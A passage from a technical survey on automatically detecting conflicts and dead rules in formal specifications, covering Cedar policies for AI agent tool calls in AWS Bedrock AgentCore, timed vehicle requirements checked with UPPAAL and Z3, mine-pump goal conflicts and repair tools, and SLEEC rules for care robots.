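Cedar denies requests by default, and a policy that forbids a request overrides any policy that permits it. Every request therefore gets exactly one decision, so conflicts and gaps as defined for decision tables cannot occur. Two policy authors can still want contradictory things, and then one author's permission has no effect and nobody gets an error message. Ranking a model spec's rules by level of authority can likewise leave a lower-ranked rule with no effect, without any warning.

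AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example with two policies on refunds:

- Permit a refund if the customer has gold status and the amount is under $100.
- Forbid a refund if the customer has gold or platinum status and the amount is under $500.

To test whether the permission ever has an effect, a checker asks for a request that satisfies it and escapes the prohibition. Let *g* and *t* stand for gold and platinum status, and *r* for the amount in dollars. The query is

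$$g \land r < 100 \land \neg\big((g \lor t) \land r < 500\big)$$

Since *g* is true, the customer part of the prohibition holds, so a request avoids the prohibition only if *r* is at least 500. But the permission requires *r* to be under 100, so the query is unsatisfiable and the permission can never allow a request. Perhaps whoever wrote the prohibition meant to block refunds *over* $500 and reversed the inequality.

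A permission can be dead for other reasons too, and a checker can separate them by adding conditions one at a time.

| The checker looks for a request that | If there is none |
|---|---|
| meets the permission's own conditions | The conditions contradict each other, such as requiring both gold and platinum status |
| also escapes every prohibition | The prohibitions cancel the permission completely |
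| also fails every other permission | Other permissions already grant everything that this one does |

The test for dead permissions misses permissions that a prohibition blocks only in part. Suppose the prohibition covered only refunds under $90. Refunds from $90 to just under $100 would still go through, so the permission would pass the test even though it had lost most of its effect. The checker can't usefully report every partial overlap, because prohibitions are meant to restrict permissions. To catch a loss like this, someone has to compare the policies before and after the prohibition was added, or state which refunds must remain possible.

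Prohibitions can also have no effect, but this is often deliberate. Cutler and colleagues describe them as guardrails, and a policy author may want one in place before anyone writes the permission it will limit. A prohibition that raises an error when Cedar evaluates it, perhaps because it refers to missing data, is more worrying. Cedar ignores policies that raise errors, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains, so a request that the prohibition should have blocked can go through. Checking policies against the schema beforehand rules out most such errors.

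### Limits on what AI agents can do

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a program that issues refunds. AWS first let customers limit these calls with Cedar in December 2025, in a preview announced in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025). The general release followed in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against the Cedar policies and blocks any that they don't permit. The gateway makes this decision without using the model, so the model can't override it. The list of tools that the gateway gives the agent also omits any that the policies would always block.

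Customers can write the policies in Cedar or describe them in English for a language model to translate. When a customer adds a policy directly, AWS can analyse it together with all the existing ones. AWS's *Policy create and update* lists checks for policies that are too permissive, too restrictive or ineffective, and AWS rejects a policy that fails any of them. Customers can turn these checks off, leaving only the test against the schema. The check for policies that are too permissive detects conditions that exclude nothing. In AWS's example, a policy allows a discount if the order has at least 100 units or fewer than 100 units, which covers every order. A solver cannot detect that a $500 limit should have been $50.

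AWS also shows how a comparison can help when someone edits an agent's policy. The old policy permits a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 units, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. The edit makes this exception apply only if the order also exceeds 200 units. This narrows the exception and so widens the permission, although adding a condition looks like tightening the rule. An order for 73 limited-edition units would now get the discount. AWS has released its comparison tools as open source (*Introducing Cedar Analysis*), so customers can run this check themselves.

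Even a correct policy depends on the data it receives. In AWS's example, the customer's status comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, but the model supplies the order quantity. Cedar can therefore enforce a minimum of 50 units, but it cannot verify that the customer asked for 50.

There is much less evidence that these checks help than that they are fast. AWS says that solver feedback makes the policies written by its language model significantly more accurate, but gives no figures. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for a system in which a person or another model first approves small pieces of the requirements, and a language model then revises its policy until the solver finds no violation of them. The system produced a policy equivalent to the reference answer in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly.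 Some of that improvement must come from the approved requirements and the repeated attempts rather than from the solver. The system also deals with dead permissions earlier than AWS does. If one requirement allows a request that another denies, it sends both back for review before anyone writes a policy, instead of letting the prohibition override the permission unnoticed.

A test on medical agents is harder to interpret. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), Mondl, Maisel and Brock used a language model to turn an 88-rule policy into Cedar, with checks for contradictory and vacuous rules, and replayed recorded agent sessions against the result. Earlier researchers had hand-coded only 23 of the 88 rules, and Mondl and colleagues present their higher block rates as evidence of better coverage. But on ordinary tasks, the Cedar policies blocked 94% to 100%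 of the sessions in which the agent tried to write to the records system. These blocks may be correct, since the policy requires confirmation before every write and the recorded agents may not have asked for it, or the rules may be too strict for the agent to do its job. Mondl and colleagues did not measure whether the agents could still complete their tasks, and they warn that developers tend to switch off protections that get in the way.

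## Vehicle requirements with deadlines

Cedar evaluates each request separately, but requirements for vehicles often depend on when things happen. In Scania's trucks, for example, the fuel gauge must match the latest valid message from the vehicle's computer if that message is no more than a second old. Rules like this can conflict under some timings and not others, so a tool has to check whole sequences of events.

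### Writing rules about time

Temporal logic adds a few operators to ordinary logic for making claims about moments in a run, which is a complete sequence of everything that happens in the system.

| Operator | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Always | $\Box P$ | *P* holds now and at every later moment |
| Eventually | $\Diamond P$ | *P* holds now or at some later moment |
| Next | $\mathsf{X} P$ | *P* holds one step from now |
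| Within *t* | $\Diamond_{\le t} P$ | *P* holds at some moment between now and *t* time units from now |

A rule that a warning light must come on within 5 seconds of a fault combines two of them:

$$\Box(\text{fault} \Rightarrow \Diamond_{\le 5}\, \text{light})$$

Without the deadline, the rule would require only that the light eventually comes on, and no test could catch a violation because the light might still come on later. The deadline sets a definite moment at which a system that has left the light off breaks the rule. Many requirements also use "until", which means that one condition holds up to the moment when another becomes true.

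### How a model checker explores states

A model checker needs a model that lists the system's states and the possible moves between them. *Model-Checking-based vs. SMT-based Consistency Analysis of Industrial Embedded Systems Requirements* (Filipovikj, Rodriguez-Navas and Seceleanu, 2018) illustrates such models with a lamp. Pressing its button turns it on dimly, and after a few seconds it switches itself off. Pressing the button again while the lamp is dim makes it bright until the next press. Here is a simplified version in steps of one second, in which the lamp stays dim for at most four seconds.

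| State | Possible states one second later |
|---|---|
| Off | Off, Dim 1 |
| Dim 1 | Dim 2, Bright |
| Dim 2 | Dim 3, Bright |
| Dim 3 | Dim 4, Bright, Off |
| Dim 4 | Bright, Off |
| Bright | Bright, Off |

Suppose the lamp must go off within 4 seconds of becoming dim. The model checker adds a counter that starts at zero when the lamp becomes dim and stops when the lamp goes off. It starts from "Off" and lists every state that can come next, then every state that can follow those, skipping any combination of lamp state and counter value it has already seen. It soon reaches "Bright" with the counter at 4, which violates the requirement. It then returns a run that leads there, such as Off, Dim 1 and then four seconds of Bright.

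The designer probably meant to allow a bright lamp, and so changes the requirement to "off or bright within 4 seconds". This time the model checker examines every reachable combination and finds no violation. This proves the requirement for runs of any length, because even an endless run can only revisit these combinations.

The difficulty is that the number of combinations of counter values grows quickly as requirements are added. Twenty requirements, each with its own ten-value counter, can produce 10²⁰ combinations. UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with continuous time, treats many clock values together, which helps a lot but doesn't stop the growth.

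### Two deadlines that trap the system

Deadlines introduce a kind of conflict that depends on what the system has already done. Langenfeld, Dietsch and colleagues, in *Scalable Analysis of Real-Time Requirements*, explain it with two abstract rules. For a dashboard warning light, the rules could be:

- Rule 1: After a fault, the light comes on within 5 seconds.
- Rule 2: After a reset, the light stays off for at least 2 seconds.

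Now suppose that a fault occurs and the system waits before switching on the light, as rule 1 allows.

| Second | Event | Light | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fault | Off | Rule 1: on by second 5 |
| 1 to 3 | None | Off | No change |
| 4 | Driver presses reset | Off | Rule 2: off until second 6 |
| 5 | None | ? | On breaks rule 2, off breaks rule 1 |

At second 4, the system has broken no rule, but it can no longer avoid breaking one. A set of rules is real-time inconsistent if it allows a history like this, which has so far broken no rule although every continuation breaks one. If *h* is a finite history and *c* an infinite continuation, the definition is

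$$\exists h.\; \big(h \text{ breaks no rule}\big) \land \forall c.\; \big(h \text{ followed by } c \text{ breaks a rule}\big)$$

An ordinary satisfiability test misses this conflict because a run with no faults and no resets satisfies both rules. Asserting both triggers exposed the conflict between the chatbot's length rules, but it does not expose this one. The solver can still satisfy both rules with a run in which the fault and the reset both happen at second 0, the light stays off until second 2, and it comes on at second 3. The conflict needs a particular gap between the two events, and asserting that both occur does not require that gap.

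Narizzano, Pulina and colleagues, in *Property Specification Patterns at Work*, had a similar problem with 75 requirements for a robot arm. One requirement limited a joint to 10 degrees per second when an object was near. To test their method, they added a faulty rule that the joint must turn faster than 15.5 degrees per second whenever the arm moves. The requirements could still be satisfied if the arm never moved near an object, so they also had to add a rule that it eventually does. An engineer can do the same with real requirements, but must first guess which situation to force.

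A developer could avoid the history in the table by switching on the light as soon as the fault occurs. But if the driver presses reset at the moment of the fault and again every second, rule 2 keeps the light off past the deadline however quickly the system reacts. Langenfeld and colleagues also point out that different parts of a program may implement the two rules. In that case, the part that runs last determines whether the light is on, and testers can easily miss the problem because most timings don't trigger it.

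Their repair for the light is a third rule that no reset occurs for at least 5 seconds after a fault. This makes the set consistent, but the new rule constrains the driver. It will hold if the software disables the reset button during those 5 seconds. Otherwise it is an unchecked assumption, and the conflict can still happen on the road.

Jéron, Markey and colleagues (2020) show that when time advances in whole steps, a checker needs to look only one step ahead, although the definition seems to require checking infinitely many continuations. If every continuation of some history breaks a rule, a series of steps that break nothing cannot continue forever from that history, because it would form an infinite continuation that breaks no rule. It must reach a dead end, where the system has broken no rule but every possible next step breaks one. A model checker can search for dead ends as it searches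 for any other state.

Failure can become inevitable well before the system breaks a rule, so an engineer who looks only at the moment of failure could miss the cause. In an example from Jéron and colleagues, a system must respond to each request after 3 to 4 time units, but 5 units after a repair signal it must stop responding for 3 units. If a request arrives 3 units after the repair signal, failure is already inevitable, but the system doesn't break a rule until 4 units later.

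### Model checking and SMT on the same truck requirements

Filipovikj, Rodriguez-Navas and Seceleanu compared a model checker and an SMT solver on 23 requirements for Scania's fuel display. One requirement is that, unless the parking brake is on, the gauge must never show more fuel than the tank contains. Previously published times suggested that SMT was much faster, but they came from studies that used different definitions of consistency. The new comparison used the same requirements and definition for both tools. It covered only invariance properties, which must hold at every moment of every run.

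| | UPPAAL (model checker) | Z3 (SMT solver) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 32 small state machines | 36 formulas |
| How the researchers produced it | By hand | Mostly with a translation tool |
| Analysis time | Under 60 seconds | Usually under 10 seconds |
| Result | Consistent | Consistent |

Filipovikj and colleagues conclude that the two tools do not differ considerably in analysis time. That is fair for one small system, which either tool analyzes in a minute, but a sixfold difference could matter on a larger one. They call for bigger tests.

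They did find that the UPPAAL model took clearly more effort to build than the SMT formula. An SMT formula only has to state what must be true, whereas a UPPAAL model must also describe how the system moves from state to state. Besides a state machine for each requirement, the researchers needed nine more to generate events, such as a change in the parking brake. The requirements did not specify how often these events happen, so the researchers allowed them in any order. They do not report how many hours either model took to build.

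*Automated SMT-based Consistency Checking of Industrial Critical Requirements* (Filipovikj, Rodriguez-Navas and colleagues, 2017) reports that the SMT solver Z3 had not finished its first analysis after 48 hours. The researchers then added the requirements one at a time and traced the problem to two sentence patterns with "until", which accounted for 27% of the requirements. They rewrote these so that events that could happen at irregular times happened at fixed intervals, and Z3 then finished within seconds.

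The rewriting made the requirements stricter. A run that satisfies the stricter version also satisfies the original, but a contradiction in the stricter version might not exist in the original. An earlier step in the translation weakened the requirements, so a contradiction in the weaker version would also exist in the original, but a run that satisfies the weaker version might violate the original. The researchers argue that the weakening cannot hide an inconsistency in requirements of this type, and the verdict "consistent" depends on that argument as well as on the solver.

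Z3 found all the contradictions that the researchers planted as a test. The original requirements passed, which is unsurprising because Scania already installs the system in all its heavy vehicles. Passing is also weaker evidence of consistency than it may seem, because both tools looked for only one satisfying run, and the two rules for the warning light would have passed both checks. In UPPAAL's case, 20 of the requirements had to be active and satisfied together in that run, and three that describe opposite behaviours were left out.

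### Conflicts in reviewed requirements at Bosch

According to Langenfeld and colleagues, an earlier feasibility study at Bosch showed that real-time inconsistencies occur in industrial specifications, but its method was slow. The longest run took over 90 minutes, and some runs ran out of memory without giving an answer. In 2019, Langenfeld and colleagues, one of whom works at Bosch, reported results from a faster tool on requirements for ten devices that the company was developing. These are the five largest sets of requirements.

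| Requirements | Of which timed | Real-time inconsistencies found | Analysis time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 109 | 3 minutes |
| 107 | 80 | 38 | 5 minutes |
| 263 | 234 | 73 | 4 hours |
| 407 | 358 | 44 | 4 hours |
| 701 | 545 | 0 | 4 hours |

Across all ten sets, the tool reported 300 real-time inconsistencies and nine vacuous requirements. The company classified about 100 of these results as major issues, although people had reviewed the requirements several times before the analysis. The check therefore found important mistakes that reviewers had missed, which is much better evidence of its usefulness than detecting planted faults or running fast.

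The total is harder to interpret. The other 200 or so results were still unclassified, and newer requirements had already replaced the ones behind them, so nobody knows what share of all the reports was important. One badly written rule can also conflict with many others, so the 109 inconsistencies in the set of 100 requirements probably come from far fewer mistakes.

Writing hundreds of requirements in a formal language took substantial effort, including declaring about 5,000 variables. Once the formal version existed, adding a changed requirement usually took minutes. Nearly 70% of all findings, including typos, duplicates and open questions, led to a correction in the requirements, and the rest led to a correction in the formalization. Engineers who get a report from such a tool therefore have to consider that the requirement may be correct and the formalization wrong.

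### Faster checks that can miss conflicts

The Bosch tool saves time by not checking every combination of requirements. It translates the requirements into a program that repeatedly lets some time pass, checks every requirement and picks the next events. A program verifier then takes each pair of timed requirements, together with all the untimed ones, and looks for a dead end. The 545 timed requirements in the largest set form 148,240 pairs, but the tool can settle about 90% of its checks by simplifying a formula, without a search. On a test set of 65 requirements, the older method had produced no answer after two and a half hours, while the new one finished in 96 seconds.

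When this tool reports a pair, the conflict is real, at least for the rules as formalized, because the program reaches the dead end without breaking any rule in the set. But the tool misses conflicts that need three timed rules. The zero in the last line of the Bosch table therefore means only that no two timed requirements conflict, not that the set is consistent. Langenfeld and colleagues expect most conflicts to involve only a few rules, which is plausible, but testing only pairs cannot confirm it.

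Jéron and colleagues start with a small group of rules and add others when needed:

1. Take two rules, ignore the rest, and search for a history that leads to a conflict between them.
2. Check this history against all the other rules. If it breaks none of them, the conflict is real.
3. If it breaks another rule, add that rule to the group and search again.

With the two rules for the warning light, the search finds the history in which the driver presses reset at second 4. If the full set also forbids resets within 5 seconds of a fault, this history breaks that rule, so the method adds the rule, searches again and finds no conflict. This avoids a false report without loading hundreds of irrelevant rules.

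They tried three versions of this idea on requirements for a factory system in which a carriage and a mechanical arm move objects onto a conveyor belt. One uses a model checker, with no limit on the length of a history. The other two use an SMT solver and search only 40 steps ahead. One of these searches for dead ends, and the other checks whether any run can safely pass through a moment when the system is one step away from breaking either of two rules. The table shows four of the six sets.

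| Requirements | Model checker | SMT, dead ends | SMT, risky moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 conflicts, 24 s | 5 conflicts, 39 s | 4 conflicts, 36 s |
| 18 | 1 conflict, 21 s | 1 conflict, 101 s | None, 55 s |
| 26 | None, 359 s | None, 141 s | None, 85 s |
| 29 | None, 5,311 s | None, 232 s | None, 138 s |

The SMT versions were slower on the small sets and much faster on the large ones. The model checker took 19 minutes with 28 requirements and 88 minutes with 29. The search for risky moments missed one conflict in each of the first two sets, while the search for dead ends found everything the model checker did. None of the methods found a conflict in the larger sets, so although the SMT versions save time there, the experiment doesn't show that they still find conflicts. Jéron and colleagues recommend running several methods in parallel.

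### Finding the rules responsible

Engineers need a minimal unsatisfiable core to correct a contradictory specification, and Narizzano and colleagues say that the verdict alone can be worthless. They demonstrate the simple method that Vuotto also describes, which drops one rule at a time, on these seven rules:

1. *A* always holds.
2. *A* never holds.
3. *B* always holds.
4. Whenever *B* holds, *C* holds.
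5. *C* never holds.
6. *A* and *B* always hold.
7. After *B*, *D* eventually holds.

| Rule dropped | Rules left | Still contradictory? | What happens to the dropped rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Yes | Discard |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Yes | Discard |
| 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | Yes | Discard |
| 4 | 5, 6, 7 | No | Put back |
| 5 | 4, 6, 7 | No | Put back |
| 6 | 4, 5, 7 | No | Put back |
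| 7 | 4, 5, 6 | Yes | Discard |

The result is rules 4, 5 and 6. Rule 6 makes *B* true, rule 4 then makes *C* true, and rule 5 forbids *C*. These rules conflict only when all three are combined.

The core that the method finds depends on the order in which it goes through the rules. Working backwards from rule 7 gives a smaller core, rules 1 and 2. The set has four minimal cores. If the engineer deletes rule 5, for example, rule 2 still contradicts both rule 1 and rule 6. The engineer therefore has to run the check again after each repair.

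A faster method splits the set in half. If one half is contradictory by itself, the method discards the other half and repeats the process. It has to search both halves only when the contradiction involves requirements from both. Narizzano and colleagues tested the two methods on 210 randomly generated contradictory sets of 240 requirements, with a limit of ten minutes each. Halving found a core in 168 sets, and dropping one requirement at a time found one in 12. With 480 requirements, neither method finished in time. The median core contained only two requirements, though real requirements may differ from random ones.

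Dropping rules works for ordinary contradictions because removing a rule can never make a consistent set contradictory. But removing a rule can introduce a real-time inconsistency, as Jéron and colleagues note. If an engineer removes the rule against early resets, the conflict between the two rules for the light comes back. A search that drops rules one at a time could therefore create the conflict it is meant to explain.

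The method solves this by first holding the history fixed, for example a fault at second 0 and a reset at second 4 with the light still off. Removing a rule can then only allow more continuations, so the method can drop rules one at a time and test whether the system can continue without breaking those that remain. For the warning light, it returns rules 1 and 2, and the engineer also sees the exact timing that makes them conflict.

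## Conflicting goals of a mine pump controller

A pump keeps a mine from flooding, but methane sometimes collects in the mine, and switching the pump on can make it explode. The controller has one sensor for high water and one for methane. This small system is a standard example in goal-oriented requirements engineering, a method in which engineers first write down what a system should achieve and then derive detailed requirements from those goals. The pump has two goals:

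- No flooding: when the water is high, the pump is on in the next time step.
- No explosion: when there is methane, the pump is off in the next time step.

If *h* stands for high water, *m* for methane and *p* for "the pump is on", the goals are

$$G_1:\ \Box(h \Rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,p) \qquad\qquad G_2:\ \Box(m \Rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,\neg p)$$

Both goals can hold forever if the water never rises or methane never appears, so they pass a satisfiability check. If high water and methane occur together, the pump has to be both on and off one step later. The search for dead ends that exposed real-time inconsistencies at Bosch would find a history that leads to this conflict. Researchers who study goals look for a more general formula that describes the circumstances in which the goals conflict. Engineers can then judge how likely and serious the conflict is, and change the goals before anyone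 builds the system.

### Three requirements for a boundary condition

A formula of this kind is a boundary condition, a notion that van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998) proposed in *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*. It must meet three requirements, given the background assumptions. For the pump, the only assumption is that the water is no longer high after the pump has run for two steps. The table shows the tests for the condition "at some point, high water and methane occur together", or ◇(*h* ∧ *m*).

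| Requirement | Test on the pump | What the requirement excludes |
|---|---|---|
| The condition makes the goals jointly impossible | One step later, the pump must be both on and off | "The water is high at some point", because the pump can simply run |
| Dropping any one goal removes the contradiction | Without the flooding goal the pump stays off, and without the explosion goal it runs | "The pump runs one step after methane appears", which breaks the explosion goal on its own |
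| The condition is not merely the negation of the goals | If the water is high without methane and the pump stays off, a goal is broken but the condition is false | "At least one goal is broken", which is no explanation |

The third requirement is weaker than it looks. *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (2022) gives another formula that qualifies:

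$$(h \land \mathsf{X}\,\neg p) \lor \Diamond(m \land \mathsf{X}\,p)$$

The formula is true if the water is high at the start and the pump is off one step later, or if the pump ever runs one step after methane appears. The negation of the two goals is the same, except that its first condition can hold at any point, not only at the start. An engineer therefore learns from the formula only that the goals fail when the controller violates one of them.

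The definition allows this because a boundary condition can mention the pump itself. To show a real conflict, the condition must leave the system's behaviour open, as "high water and methane" does. The condition "high water, and the pump stays off" fails because it already specifies what the pump does.

### Patterns, tableaux and genetic search

Van Lamsweerde and colleagues described three common patterns of goals and derived a boundary condition for each. In one pattern, *P* must eventually lead to *Q*, *Q* requires *S*, and *R* rules out *S* forever, so the goals conflict if *P* and *R* occur together. For example, a shop might promise that every refund request eventually leads to a refund and that it never makes payments to a closed account. Since a refund is a payment, the promises conflict when a customer with a closed account requests a refund. An engineer can read this result easily,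 but the method works only for goals that fit a pattern, and the pump goals as written above fit none of the three.

Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues removed most of that restriction in *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking* (2016) by using a tableau, a graph of all the ways to satisfy a set of formulas. Their tool builds the tableau for the goals and deletes the parts that contain contradictions. It then looks for paths that leave the remaining graph, turns each into a candidate formula, and checks whether the candidate meets the three requirements.

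Their worked example uses a simpler tableau, in which the pump has to respond in the same step. Three kinds of state satisfy the goals:

- There is no methane and the water is not high.
- There is no methane and the pump is on.
- The water is not high and the pump is off.

The candidate is true if the system ever enters any other state. Degiovanni and colleagues point out that this is more general than "high water and methane". Under the same-step reading, however, it is true in exactly the histories that break at least one goal, so it is equivalent to the negation of the goals. The third requirement should exclude it, but the tool checks that requirement by comparing the formulas as text and accepts the candidate because it is written differently.

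On nine specifications of two to five formulas each, the tool found 15 boundary conditions, taking 0.2 to 11.7 seconds per specification. The search can miss conditions, and its output is hard to read. The condition for a model of the London Ambulance Service has 42 literals (variables or their negations) and 59 operators. It is about twice as long as the longest formula in the experiment by Siu, Leahy and Mann, whose participants were right less than half the time. Degiovanni and colleagues call readability one of the most important problems left to solve.

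Two years later, Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues (2018), in *A Genetic Algorithm for Goal-Conflict Identification*, replaced the tableau with a search that imitates evolution. It works like this:

1. Start with all the parts of the goals and background assumptions, such as "there is methane", together with their negations.
2. Make new formulas by joining two existing ones or changing an operator at random.
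3. Use a solver to score each formula by how many of the three requirements it meets, with a small bonus for short formulas.
4. Keep the best formulas and repeat for up to 50 generations.

The researchers ran it ten times on each of 16 specifications and found at least one condition for every specification, though not in every run. The table shows four of the specifications, with the average time to find the first condition in the successful runs.

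| Specification | Formulas | Successful runs | Time to first condition | Most conditions in one run | Tableau method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine pump | 3 | 10 of 10 | 2 seconds | 53 | 2 conditions in 9 seconds |
| London Ambulance Service | 5 | 3 of 10 | 26 minutes | 129 | 1 condition in 5 seconds |
| Lift controller | 19 | 5 of 10 | 45 minutes | 7 | None in 3 hours |
| AMBA (communication inside a chip) | 27 | 6 of 10 | 2 hours | 7 | None in 3 hours |

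The genetic search handles specifications that are too large for the tableau, but the ambulance example shows that it can be far slower on small ones. It also produces too many conditions to read easily, so Degiovanni and colleagues keep only the most general ones, discarding any condition that implies another. This cuts the pump's 53 conditions to nine and the ambulance service's 129 to eight. However, every boundary condition implies that some goal is broken, so the most general formula possible is the negation of the goals, which is useless. Filtering for generality can therefore keep a vague condition and discard a specific one that an engineer could act on. Researchers have continued to look for faster searches, such as the local search in *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm* (2021).

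The 2018 paper also describes a test that separates real conflicts from disobedience. A synthesis tool tries to build a controller that meets a specification whatever the environment does, or reports that none exists. The researchers asked one such tool, RATSY, whether a controller could avoid each of two boundary conditions for the pump. No controller can prevent high water and methane from occurring together. The second condition, after some simplification, is

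$$\Diamond\big(h \land \neg m \land p \land \mathsf{X}(\neg p \lor (h \land m))\big)$$

Here the water is high without methane and the pump is on. One step later, either the pump is off or high water and methane occur together. The first case just breaks the flooding goal, and the second is the conflict already found. RATSY reported that a controller can avoid this condition. The test is crude, since a pump that never starts would also avoid it, but it identifies the right condition as the reason no controller can guarantee both goals. Degiovanni and colleagues leave further work on it for later.

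### Ranking conflicts by counting histories

Engineers with dozens of reported conflicts need to know which to deal with first. Without data on how often methane appears, they could treat all events as equally likely and calculate the probability of each conflict. This doesn't help for the pump, because both conditions eventually occur with probability 1.

In *Goal-Conflict Likelihood Assessment based on Model Counting*, Degiovanni, Castro and colleagues count histories instead. For each length *k*, they count the histories that fit the background assumptions and calculate the share that first reach the condition at step *k*. On six specifications, a counting program did this for histories of 1,000 steps in about a second. These are some of their results for the pump.

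| Length of history | High water and methane | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 8% |
| 6 | 6% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 2% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 6.2% |

The figures do not support their conclusion that the second condition is more likely in the long term and that engineers should give it priority. The share of histories that first reach a condition at a given length also falls when the condition is common, because fewer histories are left that have not already reached it. For high water and methane, the shares at lengths one to six add up to about 76%, which suggests that most histories have reached the condition by length six.

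The second column must include histories that had already met the condition, because first-time shares of 6.2% at each of 1,000 lengths would add up to far more than 100%. A fair comparison counts both conditions in the same way. Three true-or-false variables give eight possible states and 64 two-step histories. Of these, 16 end with high water and methane, and five end in the second condition. The ranking therefore wrongly puts the condition that a controller can avoid ahead of the one it can't.

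Counting could still be useful if the researchers corrected this, but engineers would learn little about a real mine from it, because it gives every permitted history the same weight and so has methane present about half the time. The researchers offer the method for projects without data, and say engineers cannot derive the correction from likelihood alone.

### Two repairs with opposite consequences

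Once engineers know about the conflict, they have to change at least one goal. *ACoRe* (Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2023) reproduces two repairs that earlier researchers worked out by hand.

| Weakened goal | New version | What happens when high water and methane occur together |
|---|---|---|
| No flooding | When the water is high *and there is no methane*, the pump is on in the next step | The pump stays off, and the mine may flood |
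| No explosion | When there is methane *and the water is not high*, the pump is off in the next step | The pump runs, and the methane may explode |

Their tool, ACoRe, searches for repairs automatically. It takes the goals and a list of boundary conditions, makes random changes to the goals, and scores each new version on four things:

- whether the goals are consistent with each other and with the background assumptions
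- what share of the boundary conditions no longer cause a conflict
- how little the text has changed
- how much of the permitted behaviour has stayed the same

For the last score, the tool estimates how many histories both the old specification *S* and the repaired one *R* permit, and divides by the number that at least one of them permits:

$$\text{similarity}(S, R) = \frac{\#(S \land R)}{\#(S \lor R)}$$

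The genetic versions of the search found at least one repair for each of the 25 specifications, and the search methods typically proposed one to eight for an engineer to choose from. Eight of the specifications had a published repair, and ACoRe found an equivalent or more general one for three of them, including the mine pump. All these methods depend on the solver being right, so Carvalho built another tool, SpecBCFuzz, that uses boundary conditions to generate test cases for the solvers.

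None of the four scores measures how bad a flood or an explosion would be. Without the assumption about the water level, the two pump repairs would score equally, because swapping "high water" with "methane" and "on" with "off" turns one repair into the other. They would change the same amount of text and permit the same number of histories. Any difference in ACoRe's scores comes from how the pump affects the water level and does not reflect whether people would rather risk a flood or an explosion.

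An engineer could declare that the explosion goal takes priority, and a tool could then reject the second repair. This would work for the pump, but the engineer would be making the important decision, leaving the tool only to write the formula. The decision can also depend on facts outside the specification. For example, stopping the pump may be the wrong choice if rising water has trapped miners and the sensor has detected only a trace of methane.

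ACoRe can also use only the variables in the specification, so it cannot suggest a fan to clear the methane or an alarm to evacuate the mine. Weakening the flooding goal makes the goals consistent, but the specification then no longer defines a response to high water when there is methane. A reviewer who sees only the repaired version may not notice that the mine can still flood.

A repair is hard to confirm with the same search that found the conflict. After the researchers weakened the flooding goal, the genetic search returned 43 more boundary conditions, three of which remained after filtering. Degiovanni and colleagues say these would need more attention and further changes. Yet the repaired goals never require the pump to be on and off at the same time, because one applies only when methane is present and the other only when it is absent. A controller can always obey both, so all 43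 must describe a controller that disobeys a goal. The tableau method found no conflict in the repaired goals.

Newer work on repair also produces competing proposals. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) presents a method that weakens specifications in GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic that separates assumptions about the environment from guarantees about the system. In one example, the method can replace an assumption with either "*a* or *b* always holds" or "*a* holds again and again". The natural compromise would be to assume that at least one of these is true, but GR(1) cannot express that. The strongest assumption in the example that is weaker than both and that GR(1) can express is "*a* or *b* holds again and again". A third proposal yields a specification that no controller can meet unless someone also weakens the guarantees.

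When an existing system fails to meet one goal, a tool can find a single best repair. Suppose a pump must start within 5 seconds of an alarm, but wear has slowed it to 8. *Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening* (2026) describes a method that changes a property's time limits as little as the system allows, which here would give "within 8 seconds". Andrew (2025), in *Weakening Goals in Logical Specifications*, similarly weakens rules that don't involve time, such as reducing "the aircraft can land in high or low wind" to "the aircraft can land in low wind". Both methods look for the strongest version of a goal that the system still meets. That criterion does not determine which of two conflicting goals to weaken, because keeping one as strong as possible means weakening the other.

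Some recent tools leave this choice to the user. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a planning assistant that finds a smallest set of conflicting goals and the ways to resolve the conflict. In its example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so the parent has to choose between them but can still go shopping. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) describes a similar tool, in which a language model suggests two ways to resolve each conflict between a robot's rules.

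## Social, legal and ethical rules for robots and care systems

The people who know most about privacy, consent and the law are seldom engineers. They can write rules for robots and care systems themselves in SLEEC, a restricted language named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms its rules cover. Feng and colleagues developed N-Check, a method for finding faults in such rules, and LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool that applies it with a solver.

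### Rules with exceptions

SLEEC rules refer to events, which happen at a particular moment, and measures, which the robot can read at any time. A request to open the curtains is an event, and whether the patient is underdressed is a measure. Five words join events and measures into rules. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) explain these words with rules for a robot that examines hospital patients.

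| Word | What it introduces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| When | The trigger | When the robot meets a patient |
| Then | The response | then it examines the patient |
| Within | A time limit | within 30 minutes |
| Otherwise | A fallback if the time limit passes | otherwise it visits the patient within 5 minutes |
| Unless | An exception, with or without its own response | unless the patient is stressed |

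The 5 minutes for the visit start only when the 30 minutes for the examination have run out. A response can also be a ban. "Not open the curtains within 30 minutes" forbids the robot from opening them for the next 30 minutes.

To check a rule with an exception, LEGOS-SLEEC moves the exception into the trigger. If *e* is the event, *A* the usual response, *q* the exception and *B* the response to the exception, then "when *e* then *A* unless *q* then *B*" becomes

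$$(e \land \neg q \Rightarrow A) \land (e \land q \Rightarrow B)$$

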